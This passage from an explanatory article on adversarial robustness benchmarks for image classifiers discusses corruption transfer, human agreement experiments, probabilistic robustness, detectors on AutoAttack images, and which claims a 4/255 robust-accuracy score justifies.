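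The evidence is mixed on whether a good score carries over to blur, noise and bad weather, which involve no attacker. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and colleagues collected, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted pictures, which agrees with the results for tissue slides and retina scans in the previous section. But in *From Snow to Rain* (2026), which tested classifiers on pictures of traffic signs, adversarial training did worse than training on simulated weather. The weather-trained methods kept about 75% accuracy under severe snow and rain. Robustness to one corruption is also a poor guide to robustness to another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), networks tuned on blurred pictures gained almost nothing on noisy ones, and vice versa.

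*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) concludes that training and testing with L-infinity alone can give "a misleading sense of robustness". That criticism is fair if the score is read as a general measure. Other changes that matter need separate tests, because no result at 4/255 measures robustness to them.

### Agreement with human viewers

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to changes that people also ignore, so it might lead the network to process images more as people do. Some evidence suggests this. Reznik and colleagues cite studies in which images optimised on adversarially trained networks also influenced people's judgments and activity in monkeys' visual cortex. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which used networks as models of the brain, found that small changes designed to shift one robust network's predictions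 also worked on other robust networks, while changes designed on standard networks mostly did not transfer.

Reznik and colleagues ran a harder test of their own, using pictures on which robust networks disagree. They took the four ImageNet networks scored in the previous section, all trained at 4/255, and made the pictures as follows.

1. Choose two of the four networks and two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car".
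2. Start an image generator from random numbers that determine the picture.
3. Adjust those numbers by trial and error until one network confidently labels the picture "lion" and the other confidently labels it "race car".
4. Keep the three pictures with the sharpest disagreement.

There are six pairs of networks and 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair, so this gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them by choosing between the two labels, and ten people judged every image. The table shows how often different predictors matched a person's choice (in %):

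| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Built against that network | 48.6 to 51.3 |
| Each of the four networks | Built against two of the others | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| 17 further robust networks | All | 67.3 on average |
| One other person | All | 81.3 on average |
| Majority of the nine other people | Built against each of the four networks | 85.0 to 86.8 |

In the first row, the average over the four networks has to be 50%, because the two networks behind an image always choose opposite labels and every human choice therefore matches exactly one of them. The finding is that no network stood out. In the researchers' simulations, if one network judged as people do, it scored about 86% and the other three averaged about 38%.

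The four networks agreed with people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even on images that all ten people labelled the same way, so confusion among the viewers cannot explain the result. When a person felt certain, the networks matched 48.0% to 52.6% of those choices, while the majority choice of the other people matched about 93%.

The 17 other networks are better evidence of a general mismatch because nobody built the images against them. They agreed with people clearly more often than chance, but 14 points less often than people agreed with each other. Networks with higher clean or robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a moderate link.

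These results do not contradict the networks' robust accuracy. The generated images are not small changes to photographs, so they lie outside the L-infinity budget, and training at 4/255 directly constrains a network's labels only near real pictures. The researchers also chose the images because robust networks disagreed on them, so the 67.3% figure is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the four networks, since it is hard to build an image that targets one particular person. The experiment does show that a robust network need not see images as people do.

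### Errors that random changes rarely find

Robust accuracy takes no account of how rare the harmful changes are. An alternative measure, probabilistic robustness, asks how often a random change causes an error. For an image x with correct label y, it is

PR(x) = probability that the network labels x + δ as y,

where δ is a random change drawn from a chosen distribution within the size limit.

The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows how much the two measures can differ. At a budget of 4 levels, the worst change causes an error, so the image isn't robust. But each pixel has nine possible settings, so the image has 6,561 variants, and only 364 produce a negative score. If every variant is equally likely, probabilistic robustness is about 94%. The gap is usually much wider in a real picture, where random pixel changes mostly cancel out.

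Probabilistic robustness is also easier to measure than worst-case robustness. If 1,000 random changes cause no errors, a tester can be 95% confident that the probability of an error is below about 0.3%, but can infer almost nothing about the worst case.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared worst-case and probabilistic robustness in 229 networks, covering seven datasets and ten designs. Adversarial training usually improved both, and in most cases it raised probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. However, it led to lower clean accuracy and a larger gap between performance on training and test images. The specialised methods kept clean accuracy high and that gap small, but produced less worst-case robustness. Networks with high worst-case robustness therefore tend to have high probabilistic robustness too, but the reverse does not hold.

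Zhang and colleagues consider the probabilistic measure more relevant to practice, because many applications need only keep the risk of error below some acceptable level. That is reasonable for noise from a camera sensor, which isn't chosen to cause errors. But someone with access to the network's gradients can search for harmful changes, so it hardly matters that they are rare. The measure also depends on the distribution of changes chosen for the test. Independent noise on every pixel is easy to generate but looks nothing like fog or a dirty lens, so a network can score 99.9% on that noise and still fail in fog or with a dirty lens.

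### Attackers who ignore the limit

Someone who wants to get a banned picture past an automatic filter has no reason to limit the change to 4 levels per pixel. Cropping the picture, rotating it or covering part of it may work just as well, and the change doesn't have to be invisible. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether closeness in a norm is a sensible model of security at all. The 2019 transfer study similarly argues that no single, easily defined kind of change is likely to capture what a network will encounter in use. Its examples of attacks that are hard even to specify mathematically include fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects.

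Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes of this kind "necessary but not sufficient", and they acknowledge that a good result on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in deployment. It is necessary because an attacker who can alter a file in any way can also alter it by 4 levels, so a network that fails at 4 levels also fails against that attacker in deployment.

An attacker who can only put a sticker on a stop sign cannot control every colour value the camera records, so failure at 4 levels does not prove that this attacker would succeed. The region-confined or sticker tests described earlier match this threat more closely.

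A small, exact limit also makes the test possible to run and repeat. Two laboratories can check that every change stays within 4 levels without asking viewers whether each altered picture still shows a cat. Allowing "any change that an attacker might plausibly make" is closer to what people worry about, but a program can't search those changes until someone defines them with a formula, and then the same objection applies to that formula.

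The RobustBench website gives further reasons to keep studying such limits. Robust networks have proved useful for adapting a trained network to new tasks, making its decisions easier to interpret, improving accuracy on ordinary images and steadying the training of image generators, as well as for security. Most of these are reasons to build robust networks and don't show that a limit of 4 levels describes a real attacker. The list also includes resistance to unseen kinds of change. One of the two works it cites for this is by Kang and colleagues, whose 2019 transfer study found that such resistance can fail to carry over.

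### Is the standard benchmark representative?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the best-known version of the test, AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, makes changes so strong that a simple detector can spot them. They also argue that results on CIFAR-10's small images do not generalise to larger ones.

One detector converts an image into frequencies, from broad shading to fine detail, and learns which strengths are typical of attacked images. It has a version that uses only the image and another that also uses the network's internal values. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the label and escaped the detector. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on every image, but none of the attacked images escaped the image-only detector. Two older attacks search for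 the smallest change that alters the label, and 53% of images escaped with DeepFool and 43% with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

The detector also worked better on larger images. On ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, it missed 11% of AutoAttack's images at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.67% at 128 by 128.

Part of the answer lies in their own results for smaller budgets. The table gives the share of images on which AutoAttack both caused an error and escaped detection (in %, 2021):

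| Budget | CIFAR-10, picture only | ImageNet at 128 × 128, picture only | ImageNet at 128 × 128, with internal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4/255 | 0.33 | 17.00 | 0.33 |
| 2/255 | 9.75 | 41.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/255 | 14.85 | 47.33 | 6.67 |

RobustBench uses 4/255 on ImageNet, and at that budget the picture-only detector is much weaker than it is at 8/255. Its published accuracy measures imply that it wrongly flagged about 46% of the unaltered pictures at 4/255, assuming half the pictures in the test were unaltered. At 1/255 it did no better than guessing. The detector that sees internal values did far better and still caught nearly all the altered pictures at 4/255, so using the smaller budget only partly answers the objection.

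The experiment has two other limits. Lorenz and colleagues did not adapt AutoAttack to avoid the detector, so detection would probably work less well than the table suggests. They also used a network without adversarial training, for which 8 levels is far more than an attack needs. AutoAttack uses the whole budget anyway because using less would not improve its result. On a network with adversarial training, the nearest errors are further away, so even an attack that looks for the smallest change would have to make a larger one.

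Detecting altered images with a separate program does not change a classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier with no detector in front of it still gives the wrong label, even if another program could easily detect the change. If a developer adds a detector, a tester should attack the two together as one system.

CIFAR-10 became the main test dataset because adversarial training takes less compute on small images, but a ranking on it may not hold for larger photographs with more classes. RobustBench has a separate ImageNet list where readers can check this directly, and that list is more relevant to anyone who plans to use a network on full-size photographs.

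### What a score at 4/255 allows a report to claim

Suppose a network labels 780 of 1,000 ImageNet validation images correctly and still labels 600 of those 780 correctly after AutoAttack at 4/255. The left column lists claims these results support, and the right column lists claims that go beyond them.

| Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|
| "AutoAttack at 4/255 left 60.0% of the 1,000 test images correctly labelled." | "The network is 60% robust." |
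| "Robust accuracy on these images is at most 60.0%." | "No change of up to 4 levels can fool the network on 60% of images." |
| "For 180 images, a change of at most 4 levels turns a correct label into a wrong one." | "An attacker will succeed 18% of the time." |
| "Network A kept more correct labels than network B on the same images, under the same attack and budget." | "Network A is more secure than network B." |
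| "We did not test rotation, blur or stickers." | "The network withstands tampering and bad weather." |
| "The score measures how stable the labels are near these photographs." | "The network recognises objects as people do." |

The second claim on the right would need a proof for each of the 600 images. The third uses a count of vulnerable images to predict how often real attacks will succeed. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because an attacker may choose which pictures to submit, may lack the network's gradients, or may make changes that the test never allowed.

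A score of 60% on 1,000 images also has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a claim about ImageNet photographs in general should read "about 60%, give or take 3 points, under this attack". Even that claim applies only to pictures like those in the validation set.

A report should not treat a good score as evidence that the network's confidence is reliable. In Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 collection, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 21% for robust networks, against 4% for the standard one, mostly because the robust networks were underconfident. Rescaling the confidence reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Robust training also often made low confidence a less reliable sign that a picture belonged to none of the known classes. An average score can also hide a weak class. Under L-infinity attacks, accuracy on deer dropped especially sharply, so a report on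 a network that must recognise one class reliably should give the score for that class.

For the network in the example, a complete statement could read: "On 1,000 ImageNet validation images at 224 by 224 pixels, the network labelled 78.0% correctly. Standard AutoAttack, limited to changing each colour value by at most 4 intensity levels (an L-infinity budget of 4/255), reduced this to 60.0%, which is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy on these images. We ran the test in December 2026 and did not test other kinds of change."
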